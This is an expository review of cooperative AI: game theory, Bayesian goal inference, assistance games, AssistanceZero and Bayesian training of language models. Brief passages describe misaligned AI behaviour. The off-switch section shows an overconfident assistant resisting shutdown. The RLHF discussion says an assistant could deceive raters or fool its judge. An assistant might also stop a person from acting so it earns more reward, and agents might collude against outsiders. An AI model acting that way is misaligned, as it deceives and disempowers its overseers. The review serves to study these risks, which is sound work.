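# Machine learning, probabilistic inference and game theory as tools for building cooperative AI

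## Cooperation problems and the tools applied to them

Cooperative AI is AI research that helps individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gave the field its name and this scope. The field draws on machine learning, probability theory and game theory, which is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The individuals are usually called "agents", a term for anything that chooses actions towards a goal, including a person, a trained program or a large language model equipped with tools. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "welfare" to mean how far a group of agents achieve their objectives, rather than their wellbeing.

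In a traffic example from Dafoe and colleagues, car A wants to cross several busy lanes. Car B is willing to leave a gap, but only if A keeps moving and does not settle in B's lane. A deal is possible, but B may never leave the gap because it cannot tell whether A will keep its side.

Economists consider one outcome jointly better than another if it leaves at least one agent better off and none worse off. Moving to such an outcome is a Pareto improvement, and an outcome that allows no Pareto improvement lies on the Pareto frontier. The frontier usually contains many outcomes, and different agents will prefer different ones, so this criterion does not settle how to divide the gains.

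### Common interest and mixed motives

The difficulty of cooperation depends heavily on how closely the agents' interests align. In a common-interest problem, the agents all want the same outcome, and the difficulty is in coordinating or sharing information. In a mixed-motive problem, their interests partly agree and partly conflict. In a purely competitive game such as chess, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate.

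Agents that share a goal can still fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on the American convention of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on the Indian convention of pulling to the left. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes before this training, and the mixed pair failed in 31 of 40 after it. The models are old, but lack of ability hardly explains the result, since each convention works well among drivers who share it.

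The stag hunt, a story that goes back to Rousseau, adds risk to the problem of coordination. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Dafoe and colleagues give it these payoffs, where a payoff is a number for how much an agent values an outcome and the first number in each cell belongs to the hunter on the left:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
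|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

Both hunters prefer sharing the stag to any other outcome, and neither gains by abandoning the other. Their interests are not identical, since each would rather be the one with the hare if the hunt fails. They may still fail to cooperate because each doubts that the other will hunt stag. If a hunter thinks the partner will do so with probability p, hunting stag has an expected payoff of p − 1.2(1 − p), while hunting hare always yields 0. Hunting stag is better only when p exceeds 1.2/2.2, or about 55 percent. Two hunters who each put the chance at 50 percent will therefore both reasonably choose hare.

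### The prisoner's dilemma

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, whatever the others do, yet all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate. The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in early 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story. A prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept quiet than if both confessed.

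Authors put different numbers on the game. The ones below, which stay the same in every later example, are those of Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a benchmark that tests language models in social dilemmas:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two players, Row and Column, each start with a payoff of 1 and choose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives Row exactly 1 more in both cases, so Row doesn't need to guess what Column will do. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Column faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although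 each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

Moving from (1, 1) to (2, 2) would be a Pareto improvement, but neither player can bring it about alone. The outcomes where only one player defects are also on the Pareto frontier, because nothing can help the player who got 0 without hurting the player who got 3. Mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff, 4, compared with 3 when one player defects and 2 when both do. It also beats taking turns exploiting each other, which would give each player an average of 1.5.

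A hunter in the stag hunt who could predict the partner's choice would solve the problem, but even a perfect prediction doesn't change a player's best move in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is the best reply to either choice.

Researchers disagree about how much such a small game can teach about real AI systems. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli argues that such experiments with current language models are poor evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the world. These famous games are probably in the models' training data, and the models react to irrelevant changes in wording, may recognise that they are being tested, and are not very strategic. The last reason now looks weaker, because Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models consistently defect when they play a social dilemma once, and that across the benchmark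 the models mostly justify their choices, at least in part, by self-interest and equilibrium play. The other reasons still hold, but they are objections to using the game as a test, and Tilli grants that it is useful for illustrating the problem.

### Four tools

**Bayes' rule applied to goals.** Bayes' rule says how to revise the probabilities of rival hypotheses when evidence comes in. When the hypotheses are goals and the evidence is something a person did, it reads:

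P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action)

Dafoe and colleagues describe two researchers choosing what to work on. Row is happy with topic C or topic D, as long as Column picks the same one, but Column much prefers C. Under their payoffs, Row should choose C only if the chance that Column will choose it is above roughly 52 percent. Suppose Row knows nothing about Column's preferences and starts at 50 percent, and so would choose D. Then Row sees Column reading a book on C. If someone who prefers C would do that with probability 0.8, and someone who prefers D with probability 0.2, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability that Column prefers C given the observed action, as (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 80 percent. Row switches to C and both are better off. The inference depends on the 0.8 and the 0.2, which are assumptions about how people with given goals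 behave. If those assumptions are wrong, Row can become confident in a mistaken conclusion.

In **reinforcement learning**, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more of it. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. Some methods learn the policy directly from experience, while others also learn a model of how the world responds and use it to plan. For example, a single learner might play the prisoner's dilemma with a partner who cooperates half the time, whatever the learner does. Cooperating earns the learner 1 on average and defecting earns it 2, so it learns to defect, which is the best response to a partner whose behaviour never changes.

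When several agents learn at once, each agent's partners keep changing, so what it has learned may stop being true. When rewards fall, it is also hard to tell whose action was to blame, a difficulty that researchers call credit assignment. Suppose two learners each start by cooperating nine times in ten, earning 1.9 on average. Each finds that defecting earns it 2.8 and cooperating only 1.8, so each defects a little more often. Defecting continues to earn 1 more than cooperating as cooperation declines, so neither learner has a reason to reverse course, and the average payoff falls from 1.9 towards 1.

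**Equilibrium analysis.** A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. One can find the equilibria of a small game by checking, for each outcome, whether any agent would gain by switching strategies alone. The prisoner's dilemma has a single equilibrium, mutual defection. The stag hunt has three, in which both hunters choose stag, both choose hare, or each chooses at random.

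Game theory can reveal problems that don't show up when agents are studied one at a time. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) imagine two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7, and the quality of the service is the lower of the two levels. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 for picking the lower level, which they split if they tie. When both pick 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, and the other then does better by dropping to 5. The same incentive applies at every level above 0, so the only equilibrium is for both to pick 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms based only on the learner's own payoff would also end up there. This happens even though the agents' goals almost match their users' goals, and finer quality levels can make the misalignment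 arbitrarily small.

Equilibrium analysis predicts that agents who reach an equilibrium will stay there. When a game has several equilibria, the analysis alone does not determine which one they will reach. Tewolde (2026) points out in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the existence of a cooperative equilibrium in theory also does not mean that a language model "will recognise it, select it, or execute it correctly".

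**Automated reasoning.** A computer can also draw conclusions by search, following the consequences of possible moves one after another, or by formal proof, deriving statements from premises by fixed rules. The two-case argument for defection above is a proof short enough to do by hand. These methods could help with cooperation because they could let an agent establish something about a partner without having watched it play. If the partner is a program with readable code, the agent might prove that it will cooperate. Simply running the partner's code can fail, because, as Conitzer and Oesterheld note, if each program begins by running the other, neither ever finishes. There are ways to avoid this problem, but they require some care.

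Dafoe and colleagues observe that agents can learn from experience to sustain a cooperative arrangement, but that experience offers little evidence about arrangements nobody has tried. An agent that reasons from a model can move directly to an untried arrangement, but its model may be wrong.

### The 2020 agenda

Dafoe and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The paper draws heavily on decades of research on cooperation by game theorists, economists and computer scientists. Dafoe and colleagues hoped these groups would make more progress with a shared vocabulary and a shared problem. The paper organises that problem around four capabilities and illustrates them with small games.

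Understanding is the ability to take into account the consequences of actions and to predict what others will do, including from their beliefs and preferences. Row's guess about Column's favourite topic is an example. Communication helps where understanding the payoffs is not enough. A hunter who says "stag" and is believed has every reason to hunt stag, so the message is credible. Communication helps much less when interests conflict. In the game of chicken, two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve, so a driver who hears "I'm going straight" may do best to pretend not to have heard.

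Commitment is the ability to make promises or threats that others can rely on. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players already know all the payoffs, so better information would not help them. But if Row can bind itself to cooperate if and only if Column does, Column gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it no longer has a reason to defect. Institutions, the fourth capability, are the norms and rules that surround an interaction, such as the convention of driving on one side of the road, a marketplace's seller ratings, or a court that enforces contracts. They can steer agents towards one of several equilibria or change the payoffs. The agenda also warned that the same capabilities can help agents collude, cooperating at the expense of outsiders.

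Dafoe and colleagues wanted more research on mixed motives, partly because most games involve some common interest. There are 144 distinct games in which two players each choose between two moves and rank the outcomes, and in the great majority the players have at least some interest in common. Yet machine learning became famous for its success in games of pure conflict, such as go, poker and StarCraft. Dafoe and colleagues found that around 10 to 15 percent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 percent in economics papers. These figures are rough because they sorted the papers by keyword. Two-player games of pure conflict are convenient because a player at equilibrium is guaranteed a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does, whereas a player who goes after the stag in a stag hunt depends on the other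 player doing the same.

By 2020 researchers were already moving on to common-interest games such as Hanabi, a card game, and Overcooked, a game about running a kitchen. Dafoe and colleagues welcomed this work but considered it insufficient, since problems of trust, deception and commitment hardly arise among agents who want the same thing. Hammond and colleagues have since given a reason to look beyond such games that seems stronger. They expect coordination failures to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at modelling one another, but think conflict may get worse, because more capable agents are also better at pursuing selfish ends. *Mixed Motive Settings*, a teaching text from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds work in the field, adds that companies have commercial reasons to make their own agents work together and so need less prompting to do it.

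The Foundation argues that developers have a financial incentive to build selfish agents, because agents that bargain well and resist exploitation are profitable. Even without that incentive, two agents that faithfully serve users who want different things will have conflicting goals. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the "vertical" problem of getting an AI system to do what its principal wants from the "horizontal" problem of cooperation among several principals whose wishes all count. They treat the horizontal problem as central to the field and leave most of the vertical one to research on AI alignment. The two problems overlap, since working out what people want matters to both.

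### Five approaches

Researchers have used these tools to develop five approaches to building cooperative AI. Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and their collaborators want an assistant to infer what a person wants. They model the assistant and the person as players in an assistance game, who share a reward function that only the person knows at the start. DJ Strouse and others who study teamwork between people and AI train an agent with many varied partners so that it can work with new ones. Jakob Foerster and others in multi-agent reinforcement learning try to develop agents that learn reciprocity by taking into account how their actions change what the other agent learns. Tewolde and Vincent Conitzer keep the agents' goals fixed and change the rules of the interaction, for instance by adding contracts or mediators, so that cooperation is in each agent's interest. Moshe Tennenholtz,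 Andrew Critch and Caspar Oesterheld study programs that can read each other's source code before acting and that cooperate because of what they find there.

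## Inferring what a person wants in order to help

People often misstate what they want when they write down an objective for a machine. A vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt earns the most reward by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes this example from a textbook that Russell co-wrote. It concludes that a machine should have the fixed aim of serving the person's objective, instead of being given a specific purpose. The machine should then learn what that objective is as it goes along.

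### From inverse reinforcement learning to assistance

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell proposed in 1998, infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces behaviour. The first algorithms assumed that the person acted optimally, and looked for reward functions that would make the observed behaviour optimal. There are usually many of these (a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal), so the algorithms needed a further rule to choose among them. Later versions assumed that people usually pick better actions over worse ones but sometimes make mistakes. They still had to assume what the mistakes look like, because behaviour alone is not enough to separate a person's goals from their irrationality.

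Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in using this method to build an assistant. The first is that the robot adopts the person's reward function as its own. A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, but not start wanting coffee itself. Giving the robot the aim of maximising the person's reward fixes this.

The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as acting alone while the robot watches. Making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make coffee. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what a button does or try making a cup itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore turned the problem into a game in which both sides act to maximise the person's reward. They called it cooperative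 inverse reinforcement learning, though most researchers now say "assistance game".

### Why an unsure assistant has reason to listen

Supporters of this approach argue that an assistant unsure of a person's goal has reason to watch the person, ask questions and accept correction, even if no one programs it to do so.

The simplest argument comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), in which a robot moves first and can take some action at once, switch itself off, or let the person decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) sets the value of switching off at zero and the value of the action at an amount that the person knows and the robot does not. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.2. If the robot lets the person decide, the person will allow the action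 when it is good and stop it when it is bad. The expected value is then 0.6, so the robot does better by leaving the person able to switch it off.

Letting the person decide can be better than acting at once even if the person sometimes makes mistakes. If they decide wrongly with probability ε, letting them decide is worth 0.6 − ε, which is better than acting at once as long as ε is below 0.4. But this works only if the robot is unsure what the action is worth. A robot that is certain the action is worth +1 gets 1 by acting and 1 − ε by waiting, so it has no reason to wait. An assistant with the right aim can therefore still resist correction if it is overconfident.

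*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compares assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. In this method, people judge a model's responses, and training favours the kind they prefer. This can reward deception, because raters can be fooled. Training on one response at a time also discourages the model from asking clarifying questions, because the benefit comes only later in the conversation. In an assistance game, the assistant's reward depends on the person's actual goal, so the assistant gains nothing by only appearing to help.

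This advantage depends on a training environment in which the reward accurately tracks the goal. That is easy in a simulation whose designer chose the goal. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest hiding the task description from the assistant and using a second language model to judge whether the assistant completed the task. For programming, they suggest tests that the simulated user cannot see. They expect such training to produce less deception, though an assistant could still earn reward by fooling the judge.

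### The assistance game defined

An assistance game has the following parts:

- a set of states S, which describe the world;
- two sets of actions, A_H for the human and A_R for the assistant (R for "robot");
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, describes what the person wants;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players share;
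- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight.

The person sees θ and the assistant does not. Both see the state and each other's actions. The person's policy π_H picks actions using the state and θ, while the assistant's policy π_R can use only the history of states and actions so far. The two policies together earn the joint return

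J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ) ],

where the sum runs over the time steps t, and E is the average over chance events and possible values of θ.

Finding the best assistant is simpler if the designer first fixes the human policy by specifying the probability of each human action given the state and θ. The assistant is then the only decision-maker, and the person is part of its environment. θ is a hidden part of that environment, and the person's actions are evidence about it. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), for which general methods exist. The assistant doesn't have to remember the whole history, because the current state and its posterior over θ contain everything relevant to its choice. POMDPs are still hard to solve because the assistant has to consider how each action would affect both the world and its own future beliefs.

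Finding the best pair of policies is harder. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that this too reduces to a POMDP, in which an imaginary coordinator tells the assistant what to do and the person what to do for every possible θ. With 10 possible objectives and 5 human actions, the coordinator must choose among 5^10, or nearly 10 million, possible instructions for the person at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the person has full information. The method also works when the person is not fully rational.

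If an assistant and a person share a reward that covers only the current task, the assistant has no reason to let the person fail in order to learn. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a learner wants to do well now, while a good coach wants the learner to do well later without help and so sometimes lets them fail. The paper therefore gives the coach its own reward, and tests it on 33 people learning to race drones in a simulator. After 40 minutes of training with this coach, lap times had fallen by 27.9 percent on average, compared with 11.3 and 6.2 percent under two other coaching methods.

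### A worked example

Suppose a person is making either soup or salad, and the assistant thinks the two are equally likely. The person reaches for a pot. If the goal is soup, taking the pot is worth 1 more than taking a bowl, and if the goal is salad, the bowl is worth 1 more. In a common model of human choice, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value for the person's goal and β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and when β is large, the person nearly always chooses the best action.

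With β = 2, a person making soup takes the pot with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88, and a person making salad takes it with probability 0.12. Because the two goals started out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 0.88 for soup.

Now suppose that helping with the right dish is worth +1 and helping with the wrong one is worth −1. Helping with soup has an expected value of 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. If the assistant asks first and gets a truthful answer, it will help with the right dish and get 1, minus a penalty for bothering the person. Asking is therefore better if the penalty is less than 0.24.

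Before the person reached for the pot, a question was worth up to 1, because a blind guess has an expected value of zero. A second action that points equally strongly to soup would raise the posterior to 0.98, and a question would then be worth less than 0.04. If the second action pointed to salad instead, the posterior would return to 0.5 and a question would again be worth up to 1. If the person corrects the assistant by putting back the onions it fetched, the assistant can update on that as another observation.

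The assistant's confidence is justified only if its β is accurate. If the person is more erratic than the assistant assumes, with a β of 0.5, reaching for the pot should raise the probability of soup only to 0.62, and a question would be worth about 0.76. An assistant that assumes β = 2 would not ask a question with a penalty of 0.5, even though it should.

### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved only very small assistance games, with around ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. A person wants to build a particular house on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and the assistant doesn't know which house. There are about 10^400 possible goals and over 20,000 possible actions, though usually only a small share of these actions are valid in a given situation. Both players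 get +1 for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and −1 for each mistake.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a policy directly from rewards. With a fixed model of the human player, PPO could easily learn to build a house when it was given the design, but it was almost useless when the design was hidden. They attribute this to the noisy reward, which depends on the human's actions as well as the assistant's. Even a sensible guess about where a block should go will also sometimes be wrong. Early in training, PPO has to learn to predict the goal and to act on its predictions at the same time. The clearest pattern at that stage is that placing blocks tends to lose points, so PPO learns to do almost nothing.

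AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It builds on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and go, which chooses moves by simulating many possible sequences from the current position and concentrating on the promising ones, a method called tree search. AlphaZero can do this because it knows the rules of the game. An assistant cannot simulate the results of placing a block unless it has some idea of what the person will do next and whether the block belongs there.

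AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network with four outputs, or "heads", which all work from the history of play. The policy head suggests actions for the assistant and the value head estimates the reward still to come, much as in AlphaZero. A third head predicts the goal by giving the probability of each block type at each location in the grid. The fourth predicts the person's next action. The tree search uses these last two predictions to estimate the reward and the next state for each action it considers.

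The assistant first plays a batch of games with the human model, using tree search to choose its actions. Training then adjusts the policy head towards the actions that the search favoured, the value head towards the rewards that followed, the goal head towards the actual house, and the remaining head towards the human model's actual moves. The actual house can be used as a training target because the goal is stored in the simulator. An extra penalty stops the goal head from overfitting to the latest houses. The updated network then plays new games, and the cycle repeats.

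Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on houses that were not in the training set:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best PPO variant got extra encouragement to place correct blocks and was rewarded only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding only the assistant's own actions could be dangerous, since the assistant may earn more by preventing the person from acting and doing the work itself. AssistanceZero performed just as well with search turned off after training, so its lead does not come from extra computation during play.

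They also compared the approach with two methods that resemble how companies train language models. One assistant learned to predict what a human builder would do next, much as a code-completion tool does. The other started from that model and learned to imitate an expert human assistant through supervised fine-tuning. With the most suitable of eight human models, the simulated builder needed 245 actions alone, 240 with the first assistant, 241 with the second and 179 with AssistanceZero.

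The results held up with real people. After building a house once for practice, each participant built it four more times in random order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, against 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the others.

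The study is good evidence that large assistance games can be solved, but weaker evidence that they work better than the methods companies use to train chatbots. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback because single moves in this game, such as a step to the left, are hard to judge. After training on 10,000 simulated games, their fine-tuned assistant had only nine recorded games with an expert to imitate, and language models can learn from far more demonstrations.

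### Acting so as to be understood

AssistanceZero learns to respond to a fixed model of a person, but people often change how they act when someone is trying to learn from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show why this makes sense.

A person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then infer that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on the items the robot makes. In the best equilibrium, the person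 makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

The same result held for a simulated robot that had to learn where the rewards lay on a grid. An expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid, while a demonstration designed for teaching visited every area of high reward. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot learned a better estimate of the rewards and a better policy from the teaching demonstrations, even though its algorithm assumed it was watching an expert.

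Researchers call the person's side of this behaviour pedagogic and the robot's side pragmatic, terms that *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) brought together. A pedagogic person chooses actions partly for what they will convey, and a pragmatic robot interprets those actions with that in mind. In principle, each side could go on reasoning about the other's reasoning forever. Lazarski and Fisac (2026) prove in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that one round is enough in some games.

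In one example, a person and a robot build a shape out of four blocks. Two are already in place, one on top of the other, and each player will add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The robot assigns A a probability of 0.2. The person wants A and puts a block at the side.

A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person is building as if alone. Someone who wants A must put the block at the side, while someone who wants B could equally well start at the side or on top. Starting at the side is therefore twice as likely under A, so when the person does this, Bayes' rule raises the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.33. The robot still favours B, puts its block on top, and completes the wrong shape. Starting on top would have made the robot even surer of B, so the person cannot get shape A with either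 move.

Lazarski and Fisac call this an inference ceiling. In general, if k actions are equally good for the true goal, m are equally good for the other goal, and the observed action is among both, then the posterior of even a perfectly rational person's true goal can rise no higher than

m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b)),

where b is its prior probability. In the block example k is 1 and m is 2. The ceiling is below one half whenever b is less than 1/3, and assuming a more rational person doesn't raise it.

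The pragmatic robot reasons one round further by modelling a person who knows how the ordinary robot would respond. If that person wanted B, they would start on top, because the ordinary robot might misread a block at the side. A block at the side must therefore mean A, so the pragmatic robot assigns A a probability of 1, whatever its prior. The person loses nothing by signalling this way, since both shapes can be finished from the move that identifies them. Lazarski and Fisac prove that a single round of such reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies whenever each goal has its own identifying action that can be used without loss. The computing time grows only in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

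Other researchers have objected that pragmatic robots rely too heavily on people behaving pedagogically. Lazarski and Fisac reply that, even if the model is inaccurate, the pragmatic robot responds more to what people do and so gives them more control. The block example supports both sides. The ordinary robot always builds B, so it is right 80 percent of the time if its prior is accurate. The pragmatic robot is always right with people who signal. With people who want B and pick their first move at random, it is wrong half the time, so if nobody signals, it is right only 60 percent of the time overall. It does better than the ordinary robot only if more than half of the people who want B choose their first block with the robot in mind. Lazarski and Fisac tested their results only with simulated players, so their work does not show how often real people do this.

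### Learning guarantees

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) gave the first efficient algorithms that provably learn to play repeated assistance games well. In each round, the person sees a preference, which may change between rounds, and acts. The assistant sees only the action and responds, and both get a reward between 0 and 1. The two players start without a common language, so they have to work out what the person's actions will mean while trying to earn reward with those actions.

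The benchmark is the total reward of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues define "assistance regret" as the gap between a fraction α of that total and what the pair earned. With α equal to 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, their algorithms' regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4). This is slower than T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and the pair eventually earns at least about 63 percent of the benchmark.

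The rate improves to roughly √T if the two sides agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, cutting the average regret to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds at this rate, compared with 10,000 times as many at the slower one.

The 63 percent comes from the difficulty of the search. With 10 preferences and 5 actions on each side, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies. A new assistant response adds less the more useful responses there already are, a property called submodularity. Efficient algorithms for submodular problems can guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best value. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every assistance game unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.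 Particular games can be much easier, as the block example shows.

In the method, the person's algorithm computes a joint plan and changes it rarely, while the assistant's algorithm adapts quickly to the current plan. The guarantee assumes that the person follows an algorithm too, that the preferences do not depend on how the game has gone, and that the assistant sees the exact reward after each round. Real users rarely give such precise feedback, so the theorems are better read as a limit on what efficient learning can guarantee than as a forecast of how well an assistant will do.

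### Inferring goals from instructions and choices

People usually tell an assistant what they want but leave out much of what it needs to know. Someone who asks for "the red key" when there are three red keys expects the listener to notice which door they are walking towards. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built a program called CLIPS that combines evidence from a person's words and actions.

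CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both players and that their instructions summarise part of it. For each possible goal, it computes a joint plan and estimates how likely the person's actions would be under that plan, using exp(βQ) as in the soup example. A language model then estimates how likely someone with that plan would be to say what the person said. CLIPS uses Bayes' rule to combine these two likelihoods into a posterior over goals, then takes the action with the lowest expected cost. For example, when it is unsure which of two red doors to unlock, it picks the one that leads to both likely goals.

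The program must not treat its own past actions as evidence about the person's plan. If it has stood still so far and counts this as part of the plan, it will conclude that the person wants something that requires no help.

In 30 puzzles with doors, keys and gems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 when it used only the instruction and 0.31 when it used only the actions. Human volunteers who judged the same puzzles averaged 0.67. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, averaged 0.29, but it dates from 2023, so its result is weak evidence about current models. Comparing the versions of CLIPS is more informative, because it shows how much words and actions add to each other. CLIPS checks every goal and plan, which becomes impossible when there are too many. It also cannot plan to ask a question, because it chooses each action as if its uncertainty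 would not matter afterwards.

In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), a model learns from many users which preferences tend to go together. A new user's answer to one question then also changes the probabilities of preferences the user has not mentioned. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the kind of calculation in the soup example to language models. In one of its tasks, a model estimates what a traveller cares about and writes a multiple-choice question to help decide between flights.

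Language models also have to learn from a person's choices over time, and they have not always done this well. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend one of three flights to a simulated user for five rounds. After each round, the user revealed the right choice. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the 624 possible users differed in their preferences. For comparison, a simple program did the same task by applying Bayes' rule exactly. Most language models barely improved after the first round. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) report that models without special training often fall back on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

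Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models in two ways. One version learned from an assistant that always gave the right answer. The other learned from the Bayesian program's guesses, which were often wrong in the early rounds. The results for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, were typical:

| Assistant | Correct after round 1 | Correct after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 37% | 37% |
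| Gemma trained on right answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma trained on Bayesian guesses | 57% | 76% |
| People acting as the assistant | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Training on wrong guesses worked better than training on right answers. Qiu and colleagues had expected this, because the guesses show a model how to stay uncertain and revise its guesses as evidence comes in, while the right answer in the first round depends on preferences that nobody could have inferred yet. The skill also carried over to new tasks. Without further training, Gemma's accuracy rose from 37 to 66 percent in recommending hotels, and from 54 to 73 percent in a shopping task with real products.

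The advantage was smaller with 500 real people as users. The original models did well from the start but did not improve over the rounds. Their early success came from the fact that most people want similar things, such as cheaper flights. The Bayesian-trained models did improve and beat the original models in at least some model families. They also beat the exact Bayesian program, which assumed that people always choose in line with their preferences, when in fact people often chose flights that did not match their stated preferences. The models in these experiments are now old, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether models trained to reason in words would benefit as much.

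In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked inside the same trained models to see whether they keep track of a user's preferences. The Gemma model trained on Bayesian guesses made the same recommendations as the Bayesian program 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the one trained on right answers. Simple statistical probes could read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both models, and the first model's estimates were closer to the correct posterior. The second model's estimates contained information that its recommendations did not use. When the researchers transplanted the first model's estimates into the second, its recommendations improved but still fell short of the first model's.

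## Learning to work with unfamiliar partners

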